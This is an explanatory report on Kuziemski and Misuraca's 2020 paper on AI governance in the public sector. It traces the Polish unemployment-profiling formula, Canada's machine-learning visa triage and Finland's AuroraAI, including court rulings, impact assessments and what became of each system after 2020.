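# Kuziemski and Misuraca's "AI governance in the public sector" (2020): the paper, its three cases and its later use

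## What the 2020 paper argued and how it was made

*AI governance in the public sector*, by Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca, is a study of automated decision-making in government, published on 29 May 2020 in the Elsevier journal *Telecommunications Policy*. It covers immigration control in Canada, employment services in Poland and personalised digital services in Finland. Its main claim is that a state's duty to protect citizens from harmful algorithms conflicts with its wish to use algorithms to become more efficient. This account is based on the published abstract and a French-language summary by a research chair in Quebec, Université Laval's *Les effets de l'IA sur la gouvernance du secteur public*. Kuziemski and Misuraca's other writings help explain their reasoning, but points found only there are not evidence of what the paper contains.

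In 2020 Kuziemski was a research fellow at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. His Aspen Institute Central Europe biography lists earlier advisory roles at the office of Poland's prime minister, the European Parliament and a British ministry. Misuraca was a senior scientist in Seville at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. He led the public-sector work of AI Watch, which the Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor how AI develops and spreads in Europe.

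The Commission also paid for part of the work. According to Université Laval, some of it was done under a contract with ELISE funding, and the research supported AI Watch. Interoperable Europe's *European Location Interoperability Solutions for e-Government* describes ELISE as an action on location data within ISA², a Commission programme on data exchange between administrations.

Misuraca and van Noordt's *Overview of the use and impact of AI in public services* (2020) is a companion study from AI Watch. They thank Kuziemski for exploratory case studies on AI and data governance, which he carried out under Misuraca's direct supervision, and they repeat the central passage of the abstract of "AI governance in the public sector" almost word for word. They also call on member states to put more resources into promoting AI in public administration, so the paper's criticism of government AI came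 out of an institution that was encouraging governments to use it.

### Automated decisions and the software behind them

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, recommend or prepare decisions about people. The amount of human involvement varies widely. According to Misuraca and van Noordt, software in the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg has processed applications for social assistance since 2016, and case workers still handle the rejected ones. The Dutch SyRI system only flagged addresses with a higher risk of welfare fraud, and civil servants chose whether to investigate.

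The software can work in two ways. In a rule-based system, people write the rules. An employment ministry might give an applicant three points for a year out of work and two for having no diploma, and offer training to everyone with five points or more. Anyone who has the rules can check the result by hand. In machine learning, developers supply records of past cases, and a statistical procedure works out which traits went with which outcomes. The Flemish child and family agency uses such a system to predict, from the regional inspection unit's data, which day-care centres need a visit. The procedure sets the weight of each trait, and the weights may change when developers retrain the model on new data.

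Université Laval reports that Kuziemski and Misuraca adopted the Commission's definition of AI as systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals, and that they used "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "automated decision-making" as synonyms. Treating the terms as synonyms has some merit in a study of public power, because a person whom an office refuses help has much the same grievance whether a statistician or a civil servant produced the formula. But it creates a problem for the paper's argument that AI is something new. That argument depends on a contrast with rule-based systems, which automated decision-making includes.

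### The double bind

The argument begins with a government's obligation to protect citizens from the harm that algorithms may do. Kuziemski (2020) gives surveillance, discrimination against minorities and wrongful administrative decisions as examples in an April 2020 essay, *The False Promise of “Ethical AI”*. The same government is short of money and would like to use automation to provide services more cheaply. *AI governance in the public sector* calls this a "tragic double bind" in its abstract: the state has "to govern algorithms, while governing by algorithms".

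A ministry that buys a scoring system faces this conflict. A strict rule on testing, explanation or appeal would protect the people the system scores, but it would also make the ministry's own service slower and more expensive, and the ministry may be the one drafting the rule. A food inspectorate has no comparable reason to be lenient with restaurants, because it does not run any.

How severe the double bind is remains an open question. Kuziemski and Misuraca note in the abstract that people have long debated whether one body can perform both roles at all. In the companion study, Misuraca and van Noordt say more mildly that the public sector's predicament is "often" a double bind, and they no longer call it tragic. The milder version is easier to defend. States already run hospitals and police forces while setting the rules for them, and they manage the conflict, with mixed success, by giving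 courts, auditors and data protection authorities some independence from the ministries. On that reading, the double bind is a serious conflict of interest, and the damage it does depends on how strong those independent bodies are.

The next step in the argument is that AI differs from the software that governments have used for decades. In the abstract Kuziemski and Misuraca trace the challenge to the intrinsic properties of algorithms, which create "externalities" that rule-based programming lacks. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who made the choice; here, presumably, on the citizen and not on the office that installed the system. The abstract does not list the properties. Misuraca and van Noordt give four:

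- computing power on a scale that human minds cannot follow
- a capacity to "learn", in the sense of producing new knowledge without proper supervision
- an ability to profile people, by sorting their traits and behaviour into categories
- a tendency to nudge, by giving people incentives to comply.

Only the second of these clearly separates machine learning from older software. Civil servants can also profile people with a points system they wrote by hand, and the companion study classes the Polish system as rule-based. The conflict of interest arises with any software that saves the administration money at a citizen's expense, whether or not it uses machine learning.

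Kuziemski wants governments to enforce existing laws more strongly. He attacks "AI exceptionalism", the idea that AI needs its own unique standards, because he thinks it moves decisions out of public debate and into closed circles of experts. The companion study likewise recommends treating AI governance as an extension of data protection and competition law. The paper's emphasis on what is new about AI should therefore not be read as a call for a separate body of AI law. The two positions are compatible if old laws can reach the new kinds of harm that a technology causes.

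### How the authors studied the three countries

The study was qualitative. Université Laval lists its methods as an analysis of documents and regulations, semi-structured interviews and three case studies. In such interviews, the researcher brings a set of topics but can follow up on whatever the other person raises. Kuziemski and Misuraca interviewed civil servants, public service managers, public entrepreneurs and academics. They then grouped their findings for each country under four headings, covering the system's goals, drivers, barriers and risks.

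A design like this is good for showing how a system came about. Documents show which law permitted it and what its sponsors promised, and interviews can show why officials wanted it. One well-documented case is also enough to refute the claim that administrative software is always a neutral tool. But the design cannot measure a system's effects. To find out whether a system treated people worse than the clerks who previously did the work, a researcher would need to compare decisions before and after its introduction, or between offices with and without it. Another limitation is that the interviewees include people who commission, run and study such systems, but no visa applicants or job seekers.

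The paper's three cases also cannot show what is typical. Misuraca and van Noordt collected 230 examples of AI in European public services and found that granting rights and benefits was the least common use. Chatbots and digital assistants were the most common type, with 51 cases. They warn that their collection is not a statistically significant sample, but it suggests that immigration control and allocating help to unemployed people were at the high-stakes end of what governments were doing. It is sensible to look for danger in such cases, but they are a poor basis for estimating how widespread it is. According to Université Laval, "AI governance in the public sector" mentions no limitations of its research.

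### Power, scrutiny and democratic control

Kuziemski and Misuraca's central finding is that even a minor application of AI in the public sector can become an instrument for controlling citizens. According to Université Laval's summary, this control took a different form in each country. In Canada, it meant defining the political community and judging who belongs to it. In Poland, it meant ranking citizens as a "good investment" or a bad one. In Finland, a public service became a means of centralising sensitive personal data. Kuziemski and Misuraca also argue more generally that adopting AI tends to increase control over physical space, vital resources and information, and the three cases correspond fairly neatly to that list.

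The abstract describes this as intensifying existing "power asymmetries". The state already had more power than a visa applicant or an unemployed person before it automated anything. Kuziemski suggests that one way automation widens the gap is by appearing objective, so that its outputs work almost like law and leave little room for context or redress. A person can argue that a clerk misjudged their situation, but it is harder to dispute a score, especially without knowing how the office arrived at it. This mechanism is plausible, but interviews and documents can only illustrate it, not establish that AI usually has this effect. A system that gave applicants reasons and an easy appeal might well have the opposite effect.

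Accountability, the duty of a public body to explain and justify a decision to someone who can challenge or correct it, came largely from outside the administration. Université Laval reports that the Canadian and Polish cases showed that civil society and universities played a crucial role, examining the systems during goal-setting, public procurement and implementation. The first two stages are easy to overlook, but by the time a system is running, the government has already decided what it is for, and the contract with the supplier may have settled what outsiders can learn about it. This outside scrutiny is encouraging, but it depends on campaigners and academics having enough time, money and access, and they cannot order a ministry to stop.

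Kuziemski and Misuraca stress that the state shapes AI both by adopting the technology and by writing the rules for it, and they want room for alternative ways of organising the digital world, within the limits of democratic control. Their underlying concern is democratic legitimacy, the standing that a public decision has because democratic procedures authorised it and can change it. In the essay, Kuziemski argues more sharply that voluntary ethical codes rest on the assumption that everyone already agrees about the values at stake, and so cut off the political dispute that democracy consists of. He cites a Berkman Klein Center review of around 50 sets of AI principles, which clustered around eight themes, such as privacy and fairness, and left out structural inequalities of power.

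While the paper was being prepared for publication, the COVID-19 pandemic provided a new example of the double bind. Governments, which are supposed to protect citizens' privacy, were building contact-tracing apps that collected their data. According to Université Laval, Kuziemski and Misuraca saw a dilemma in these apps, which offered more efficient management of the pandemic in exchange for less protection of the fundamental right to privacy. They also worried about what would happen to the data and digital infrastructure after the crisis, and that governments would be tempted to keep restricting individual rights. In May 2020 they could only warn about what might happen after the crisis, as it was too early for findings.

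### The case for a common framework

Kuziemski and Misuraca conclude from the three cases that governments need a common framework for evaluating the potential impact of AI in the public sector, partly because that impact is hard to measure. A company that introduces a bad product will usually lose customers and can learn from the loss, but people dealing with an immigration office cannot go elsewhere. According to Université Laval, the main difference between evaluating innovation in the private and public sectors is that the public sector may have no market, so evaluation relies mostly on self-reported measures such as interviews and surveys. This makes an agency the main source on whether its own system succeeded.

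Kuziemski and Misuraca here propose the OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* as a basis for developing public-sector indicators. The manual, first published in 1992, is the international reference guide for collecting and using data on innovation. Its chapter on concepts supports their diagnosis. The OECD observes there that, without prices for government services, researchers have relied on subjective reports of greater efficiency or happier users, and that good outcome measures generally exist only for specific innovations, such as a new hospital treatment. It adds that studies of selected innovations can be detailed but may rely on unrepresentative samples, a caution that also applies to the paper's own cases.

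The manual is a limited remedy. Université Laval calls the manual's guidelines universal, but the OECD states that it did not expressly design them for sectors other than business, although research shows that many of the concepts apply there too. A more basic difficulty is that the manual helps statisticians record innovations and their results, which does not show whether an unemployed person received a fair hearing.

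The companion study gives an idea of what a fuller framework might contain. Misuraca and van Noordt propose comparing the situation before and after a system is introduced, and judging public value by outcomes, trust and legitimacy, service quality, and efficiency. They planned to test this approach with at least 30 completed questionnaires and at least ten in-depth case studies, so in 2020 it was still a research programme rather than a working tool. They also leave open the hardest choice, which is what to prioritise when a system raises efficiency but lowers trust. Of the 230 European cases in the study, 157 aimed mainly at better performance and only 24 at greater openness, which suggests that administrations would be inclined to favour efficiency.

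A common framework is in some tension with Kuziemski's April essay, where he objects to any single list of recommendations for all levels of government and asks for detailed rules that fit their context and have democratic backing. The two demands are compatible if the framework standardises only the questions and the evidence, so that people in different countries can compare results, and lets each legislature decide what to permit.

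## The three government systems up to 2020

When "AI governance in the public sector" came out in May 2020, its three cases were at different stages. Poland had already abandoned its system for sorting unemployed people, Canada was running its visa software as a pilot, and Finland's AuroraAI was still largely a plan. The Polish software added up points that civil servants had chosen by hand, while part of the Canadian system learned its rules from past applications.

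### Profiling in Poland, 2014 to 2019

Before 2014, caseworkers in Polish job centres decided who received training or a subsidised job. They mainly checked whether a person belonged to a group the law treated as disadvantaged, such as single parents or the long-term unemployed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, report that critics found this process opaque and uneven across the country, and thought it favoured better-qualified people. Supporters of an algorithm argued that it would apply one standard everywhere and make spending more efficient.

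From May 2014, Polish job centres had to profile everyone who registered as unemployed, sorting them into three groups with different rights to help. Anyone who refused profiling lost the legal status of an unemployed person. That status mattered even to people who expected no help in finding work, because in Poland it brings free health insurance. Fewer than 17% of registered people received unemployment benefit.

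The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from the registration record, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. According to the Polish Constitutional Tribunal's judgment on profiling, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), people answered in their own words and the caseworker matched what they said to a closed list. If someone gave several reasons and the software accepted only one, the caseworker chose which to enter. The score therefore depended a good deal on the caseworker's judgement.

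Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total meant that the state considered the person harder to employ. The maximum was 155. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a simple sum with two thresholds:

| Profile | Total points | Help the law allowed |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | Mainly job offers; training, vouchers or start-up money only in "justified cases" |
| II | 23–59 | Nearly everything a job centre offered, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised work |
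| III | 60 or more | Group counselling and workshops, special programmes, outsourced support, supported employment |

A woman might give the following answers and score zero on everything else:

- she registered mainly to get health insurance (4 points)
- she would not have registered if she had insurance from another source (4 points)
- she sees no chance of finding work and thinks the job centre should find it for her (7 points)
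- she is a woman (1 point).

Her total of 16 puts her in profile I. If she also cannot say when she could start work, she receives another 8 points and moves to profile II with 24. An answer scored as a sign of poor motivation would then give her access to training that she could otherwise get only as an exception.

If she is also over 50, has a serious disability, left school after lower-secondary education, has been out of work for two years and lives in a remote village, her score rises by 29 points to 45. Two more 8-point answers would raise it to 61 and put her in profile III, where she would lose access to most of the regular help.

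The effect of a point therefore depended on a person's score. The ministry explained in its manual that women had objectively weaker chances on the labour market. The extra point for being a woman could lead to more help near the lower threshold but take help away near the upper one.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that the scoring reflected an ideal of the unemployed person as self-reliant and eager for personal development. Someone who wanted work to keep active scored 0, someone who needed to support a family scored 1, and someone whose relatives expected them to work scored 6. The questionnaire also treated poor rural transport and discrimination against women as individual shortcomings. The researchers deliberately did not examine whether the score predicted who would find work. They report that civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire and a statistician revised it only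 slightly, so officials' opinions about how unemployed people should behave strongly influenced the points.

The calculation may have been more complicated than a single sum. A 2016 judgment of Warsaw's administrative court (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie), *II SAB/Wa 1012/15*, sets out an account of the ministry's manual given by the Panoptykon Foundation, the Polish activist organisation that had brought the case. According to Panoptykon, the software produced two sub-scores, one for a person's distance from the labour market and one for their readiness to work, and some questions counted more than others. The worked example uses the simple sum.

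Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The ministry told the Warsaw court that people in profile III received the most intensive support. This claim had a basis in law, which reserved a special programme of social integration for them, but job centres did not have to run such programmes. Panoptykon collected information from 104 randomly chosen offices and found that 40 had started neither the integration programme nor any special programme. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that problems of access may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The one advantage of profile III was that people in it kept their health insurance without having to look for work.

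When the ministry surveyed all the job centres, almost 45% of respondents said that profiling did not help them direct support better, while almost 35% found it useful. Caseworkers could override the software if they gave written reasons, but they rarely overrode it.

Kuziemski and Misuraca describe a state that ranks its citizens as good or bad investments. The treatment of profile III fits that description. Profile I fits it less well, because the state also spent little on the people it rated most employable, expecting them to manage on their own. Most of the money was meant for the middle group.

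### How the Polish formula became public

The employment act listed the three profiles and the help that went with each, but not how people were assigned to them. In 2014 the online newspaper *Dziennik Internautów* published a leaked copy of the ministry's manual for job-centre staff, which listed the permitted answers and showed that each one carried points. That year the ministry also gave Panoptykon the questions and asked it not to circulate them, but Panoptykon put them on its website.

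In July 2015 the Panoptykon foundation asked for the points given for each answer and the thresholds between profiles. The ministry replied that these were not public information, and the foundation took it to court. There the ministry argued that the scoring, like a blank exam paper, did not concern any particular person's case. It also warned that people who knew the points would rehearse their answers and end up with help that did not suit them.

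This worry was reasonable, but secrecy had not solved the problem. Niklas reports that unemployed people still tried to game the system, and that some caseworkers adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. The main effect of secrecy was that people had to guess which answers would help them.

The court ruled for Panoptykon on 5 April 2016, almost two years after profiling became compulsory. It reasoned that the scoring was public information because the authorities had fixed the points in advance and a caseworker's assessment could not change them. It ordered the minister to deal with the request within 14 days of receiving the final judgment. The judges also noted that the ministry should have issued a formal refusal on grounds of secrecy if it wanted to rely on them. The scoring rules became public after the ruling.

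### The Constitutional Tribunal's judgment

A second case, K 53/16, concerned the law behind the system. Poland's Ombudsman brought it in December 2016, and the Constitutional Tribunal decided it unanimously on 6 June 2018. The Tribunal's official English text is *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018).

The Tribunal ruled for the Ombudsman on personal data. Article 34a(3c) of the employment act let the minister decide by regulation how job centres set a profile. The Tribunal found this inconsistent with the constitution's protection of personal information and with its limits on what a statute may leave to a regulation. The provision was to lapse 12 months after the judgment was published. By then the minister was almost alone in defending it, as the speaker of parliament, the Prosecutor General and the data protection authority had all agreed that the act gave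 too little guidance.

The Tribunal rejected the Ombudsman's challenge on appeals. It held that the act's lack of a separate way to challenge a profile was consistent with the constitutional rights to a court hearing and to appeal against first-instance decisions. The Ombudsman had argued that a profile could shut a person out of help that the job centre offered to others, and that caseworkers did not have to give reasons that a court could examine. The speaker and the Prosecutor General replied that profiling was a technical step and not a final decision about anyone's rights. The minister added that an appeal body would have to judge an unrecorded conversation, and that people could always ask the job centre to profile them again.

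The judgment strengthened democratic control, because a ministry could no longer decide by itself which personal data a profile would use, but it did much less to make the system accountable to the individual. After the two cases, a woman in profile III could find out what each answer was worth, but if she thought the caseworker had matched her words to the wrong answer, her main remedy was to ask the same office to repeat the profiling. Such mistakes are hard to find from outside, and publishing the formula does not reveal them.

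The government withdrew profiling in 2019, although the Tribunal had not forbidden scoring as such and parliament could have written the missing rules into the act. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, one of the many reasons was a finding by the Supreme Audit Office that excluding people in profile III was discriminatory.

### Canada's visa pilot

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, started its pilot in 2018 to cope with a growing number of visitor visa applications. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020), the software helped officers triage applications, or sort them by how much attention they needed from an officer. The summary covers online applications from China. Nalbandian's *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021) also describes a system for online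 applications from India. The two countries together made up about 52% of all such visa applications in 2018.

Applications went through two sets of rules. Experienced officers had written the first set, which picked out cases that needed a person's attention from the start, for example because of a possible criminal record or a child travelling alone. The remaining applications went to a model that IRCC had trained on applications approved between 2015 and 2017. This model sorted them into three tiers of complexity.

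In Tier 1, the simplest, the software approved the applicant's eligibility, meaning that the person met the visa requirements. A typical case was a returning visitor with a good travel history. In Tiers 2 and 3, the software only assigned the tier, and officers assessed eligibility. Officers also checked every applicant's admissibility, which covers matters such as security, criminality and health, and made every final decision. The software could therefore speed up an approval but could not refuse anyone.

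IRCC tested the model by giving officers 10% of each day's Tier 1 applications without telling them that the software had already approved them. Up to February 2020, officers agreed with the software 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the software was not approving people whom officers would have found ineligible, but it does not show whether the officers were right. The test also left out Tiers 2 and 3, so it could not detect straightforward applicants whom the model had wrongly sent for closer scrutiny.

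Nalbandian credits IRCC with choosing a model that people can understand, after finding that an opaque one performed only slightly better. She is less satisfied with how responsibility was assigned. A director general approved the officers' rules and became the official decision-maker for every automatic approval, but never saw the applications. Officers were also told not to reopen a Tier 1 eligibility decision unless new information came up, which could make them complacent. The National Research Council, itself a government body, called the method excellent before the launch.

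Most of what outsiders know about the pilot comes from the department. Nalbandian contacted 198 people through LinkedIn, and 89% of them did not agree to an interview, many because they feared sharing confidential information. According to the privacy summary, the system collected no new personal information. The summary also lists nine privacy risks that the department had resolved or planned to resolve.

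The best-known objections came in September 2018 from the Citizen Lab and the International Human Rights Program at the University of Toronto. In *Bots at the Gate*, Gill and Molnar (2018) argued that automating immigration decisions threatened to violate domestic and international human rights law. People without citizenship often have weaker legal protection and less access to legal expertise, which makes it hard for them to contest a mistake. Gill and Molnar also warned that the government might extend automation beyond visitor visas to judging whether a marriage is genuine or whether a person is a "risk".

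*Bots at the Gate* called for a freeze on new systems until existing ones met a binding government-wide standard. It also called for an independent oversight body, open source code with limited exceptions, and a public list of every system in use. The researchers' own experience showed why a list was needed, as they had submitted 27 requests for government records that February and were still waiting for replies when the report came out. The report warns about where automation could lead, but it does not establish that the visitor visa pilot violated anyone's rights. A system that can only approve applications is also a weaker example of the danger than one that recommends refusals.

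Kuziemski and Misuraca see Canada as judging who belongs to its political community. That is a strong claim about software that sorted visitors, who were not asking to join that community. Their view is more convincing as a point about unequal treatment at the border, since people who resembled earlier successful applicants faced an easier process.

### Finland's AuroraAI

AuroraAI began as a proposal in a 2017 report for Finland's national AI programme. The report suggested a Siri-like digital assistant, called Aurora, that would help citizens find public services. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Finland*, describe how the plan grew broader and vaguer after the Ministry of Finance took it on. AuroraAI now aimed to connect public bodies, companies and charities in one network and to offer people services that matched their "life events", such as moving to a new city to study, losing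 a job or retiring.

In *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, Leikas, Johri and colleagues (2022) explain the intended design in more detail. Users would answer questions about their situation, describe it in their own words or agree to share data from official registers. The system would use this information to build a digital profile, called DigiMe, covering eight aspects of wellbeing, including health, education, income and social relationships. It would then compare the user with a cluster of people with similar profiles and recommend suitable services, much as streaming platforms suggest films.

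The plan was attractive because someone who loses a job may need benefits, retraining and health care from separate offices, each of which sees only its own part of the problem. But the recommendations depended on combining data that different branches of government had collected for different purposes. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi note that the national programme's final report in 2019 called the existing law on combining such data "very challenging". The report suggested trials in which volunteers would consent to new uses of their data while the government worked on new rules.

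The design also made it hard to keep users anonymous. The planners initially promised full anonymity, but the system would have to follow the same users over time to measure whether its recommendations improved their lives, so the planners introduced accounts and stored profiles. The programme's Ethics Board, which started work in autumn 2020, judged that this change seriously compromised the original promise and that the privacy questions needed a completely new analysis.

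Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi raise a different objection, about who decides what to recommend. A system that detected the statistical signs of a divorce and offered relevant services would probably offend people, even if the prediction was right. Recommendations also affect how many people claim a benefit or see a doctor, so a ministry could use them to improve wellbeing or to save money, and the plans did not specify which aim came first.

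Kuziemski and Misuraca criticised AuroraAI for centralising sensitive personal data. In 2020 this was a judgement about the system's design, since its results for citizens were still hypothetical. The word "centralising" is also open to dispute, because Leikas and colleagues describe a system that would store users' information in a distributed and anonymous form. But a profile that links a person's health, income and relationships can reveal more than the separate records do, wherever the data is kept. The Ethics Board wanted to know whether users would be able to see which organisations held their data and whether they could stop a particular provider from receiving it.

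## What happened to the systems after 2020

Of the three systems, only the Canadian one is still running. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has extended it to visitor visa applications worldwide and built similar tools for other kinds of application. Finland's AuroraAI was due to go offline at the end of 2023. Poland had already ended profiling in 2019, and researchers have since obtained internal ministry documents that show how officials designed the formula.

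### The expansion of Canada's visa system

IRCC (2022) announced in January 2022 that its software would now help sort and process every visitor visa application submitted from outside Canada. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the immigration minister, the department updated the pilot's models for China and India and added a third model that works the same way for the rest of the world.

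By 2022 the software had helped process more than a million applications. IRCC reported that routine applications could now go through the assessment 87% faster, but gave no figure for the others.

The department says the software "never refuses or recommends refusing applications", and it repeated this in the 2026 briefing note. It also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. This precaution is sensible because an officer who has to assess eligibility will usually know that the software did not approve it.

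The assurance covers only refusals. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine models that automate part of a decision. Four combine officers' rules with rules derived from data analysis, and five use only rules that officers wrote. Two of the nine, one for electronic travel authorisations and one for an emergency programme for Ukrainians, can approve some applications without an officer.

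IRCC has also introduced automation in marriage and risk assessment, two areas that Gill and Molnar had warned about. In 2021 it began automating some eligibility approvals for spouses and partners already in Canada, and in 2024 it began doing so for those overseas. In 2023 it launched the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers had confirmed fraud or other misuse. The department uses these patterns to select new applications for further checks.

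The tools for spouses can only speed up an approval. The integrity tool cannot refuse anyone either, and IRCC does not show its results directly to the officer who decides. But it can subject people to closer scrutiny because their applications resemble earlier fraudulent ones. That makes it closer than the visitor visa pilot was to Kuziemski and Misuraca's picture of software that helps judge who belongs.

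### What visa applicants can find out

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment for systems that make or recommend decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire with weighted answers, and the total score places the system on one of four impact levels. Level 1 brings few duties. For example, a tool that helps to order a workload of claims was rated level 1 and needed no peer review or public notice, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that tool. IRCC published its assessment for visitor visas three days before it announced the expansion. The visa system is at level 2, "moderate", which requires a peer review, basic bias testing and a way for a person to override the software.

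In *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), University of Toronto researchers Das, Ahmed and colleagues examined what IRCC disclosed in the visa assessment. They found that only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk call for a long answer. IRCC says the software is not difficult to interpret, but gives little detail on which features of an application the software uses or how it separates simple cases from complex ones. IRCC mentions bias tests and audit trails, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. It also rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software can only approve.

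The National Research Council wrote the published peer review in 2018, before the directive took effect and before much of the system existed. IRCC acknowledges in the public record for its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The review also cannot have covered the third model, which IRCC introduced four years later.

Das and colleagues then compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected about 3,200 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration. They used software to sort the posts into 42 groups by topic, and closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas.

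They found that applicants tried to work out the rules from each other's results. One user described a friend who had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours and was refused a transit visa. The refusal letter called his finances insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Others wondered whether their nationality or a US visa would affect how quickly IRCC dealt with them. The question about nationality is reasonable because IRCC runs separate models for China, India and everywhere else, although it describes the process as uniform in its documents.

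A pregnant woman whose parents' application had failed wanted them with her for the birth and did not know whether to apply again right away or wait until the next year. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment overlooks the harm caused by such waits, because IRCC treats the system's effects as moderate and reversible. They add that people with routine applications gain most from faster processing, while those with complicated ones may still wait a long time.

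The study is better evidence about applicants' understanding than about the software. The three groups of posts made up only about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts, and the researchers do not treat them as representative. Because applicants cannot tell whether the software affected their case, and officers make all the refusals, the study cannot show that triage caused a particular delay or refusal. Showing that would require IRCC's records of how it sorted each application and what happened next. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, an article about the study, reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the triage system produces uneven outcomes.

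IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers assess every application fairly and consistently, regardless of the applicant's country of origin. It said that its tools are "primarily rules-based", work under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions. It also pointed to its published assessments and a public register of AI systems, and said that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. The claim that the tools make no decisions seems inconsistent with the department's own list, which includes two that give final approvals.

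The reply also leaves out the sorting. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role. Outsiders can now learn much more than they could in 2018, partly because the department publishes a list of its tools, as Gill and Molnar had asked. This openness helps researchers and lawyers study the system as a whole, but it does little for an applicant who wants to know what happened to one file.

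### How the Polish ministry made its formula

In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) compared Poland's profiling formula with the law it was meant to implement and traced who made the main decisions. The labour ministry gave them internal presentations and statistical reports and answered their written questions. They also interviewed twelve people who had worked on the formula or the legislation.

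One might expect parliament to pass a law first and programmers to turn it into software afterwards. In Poland, most of the formula came first:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | The ministry starts work on profiling |
| January 2013 | A first version with questions and scores is ready |
| July 2013 | The ministry publishes the draft act |
| July–September 2013 | 24 job centres test the questionnaire |
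| December 2013 | The ministry completes the formula and then publishes the draft regulation |
| March–May 2014 | Parliament passes the act and the minister issues the regulation |
| 2015 | The ministry changes the formula |

A member of the team recalled that the planned law was "top secret", so they did some things "a bit in the dark".

The act that parliament passed required only that help be appropriate to a person's needs. The minister's regulation listed 15 factors without saying how much each should count. The formula filled these gaps, sometimes in ways that conflicted with other laws. For example, when people were asked what they could do to improve their chances of finding work, the ministry counted a willingness to work without a contract in their favour, although Polish labour law requires a written contract or written confirmation of its terms.

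The ministry also decided in advance that 20% of people should be in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and it tested versions of the formula on the pilot data until the results came close. This is very different from measuring need, because designers can produce that split whatever the scores measure. If 1,000 people take part in a trial, designers can rank them by score and put one threshold after the 200th person and another after the 800th. The ministry could also adjust the coefficients by which the software multiplied the points for distance from the labour market and readiness to work, which supports Panoptykon's account of the calculation over the simple sum.

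In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15 without the knowledge of parliament or the public. It estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. The shares Niklas reported match neither target, with only 2% of people in profile I.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that power in this case lay mainly with the ministry, although researchers on digital government have often warned that programmers and statisticians gain power when they translate laws into code. A team of ministry officials and staff from eight job centres agreed on the questions and initial scores through discussion. The statistician joined later and was asked only to improve the questionnaire and produce the split that the ministry wanted. The ministry had already chosen the shares, so whoever programmed the thresholds did not decide how many people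 would have access to training.

The ministry had practical reasons for working this way. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received training, subsidised work or similar help, yet about 90% belonged to groups that the law gave priority. More money was hard to get. The formula limited the share with full access to 60%, and later to 70%, without an open debate about whom to exclude. It also gave the ministry influence over job centres, which belonged to local government and did not take orders from the ministry.

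The interviewees were recalling events from several years earlier, but the ministry recorded the 20–60–20 target in its own 2013 report. The Polish case therefore strongly supports Kuziemski and Misuraca's claim that automation can increase the state's power over citizens, but it changes the explanation. The ministry gained power by making political choices where parliament could not see them, using a points system that people could have calculated by hand. The Constitutional Tribunal's 2018 judgment would not have solved this problem, because parliament could have moved the list of personal data into the act and still left the scores and target shares to the ministry.

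Poland's parliament repealed the profiling rules in April 2019. Kuba and Staszewska explain in *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* (2022) that job centres have since relied on an individual action plan, which takes account of a person's education, experience and ability to work. They warned that profiling might return, because parliament had dropped it for formal reasons and other countries were becoming more interested in it. Poland replaced its employment act in June 2025. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur's article, published that August, still treats profiling as having ended in 2019, but it concerns the old system and is only indirect evidence about the new act.

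### The end of AuroraAI

Finland's AuroraAI programme ran until the end of 2022 and spent €9.7 million of its €11.2 million budget. The official final report, Ruostetsaari's *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (2023), lists the programme's main technical products as an engine for recommending services, a shared interface for connecting them, an account for managing user profiles, and chatbot software. An outside evaluation found that the programme had delivered what the government required and broadly met its goals, but that the goals were so general that success was difficult to judge.

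A state agency took over the main components and planned to develop them further. But in October 2023 it was announced that the network would no longer be maintained and would go offline at the end of the year.

In *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023), published by the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, the technology researcher Santeri Räisänen describes what users encountered. AuroraAI was an add-on to Zekki, a service that asked young people ten questions about their wellbeing and gave them recommendations compiled by social workers. In some larger municipalities, AuroraAI added its own recommendation, which was always outreach youth work, whatever the person had answered.

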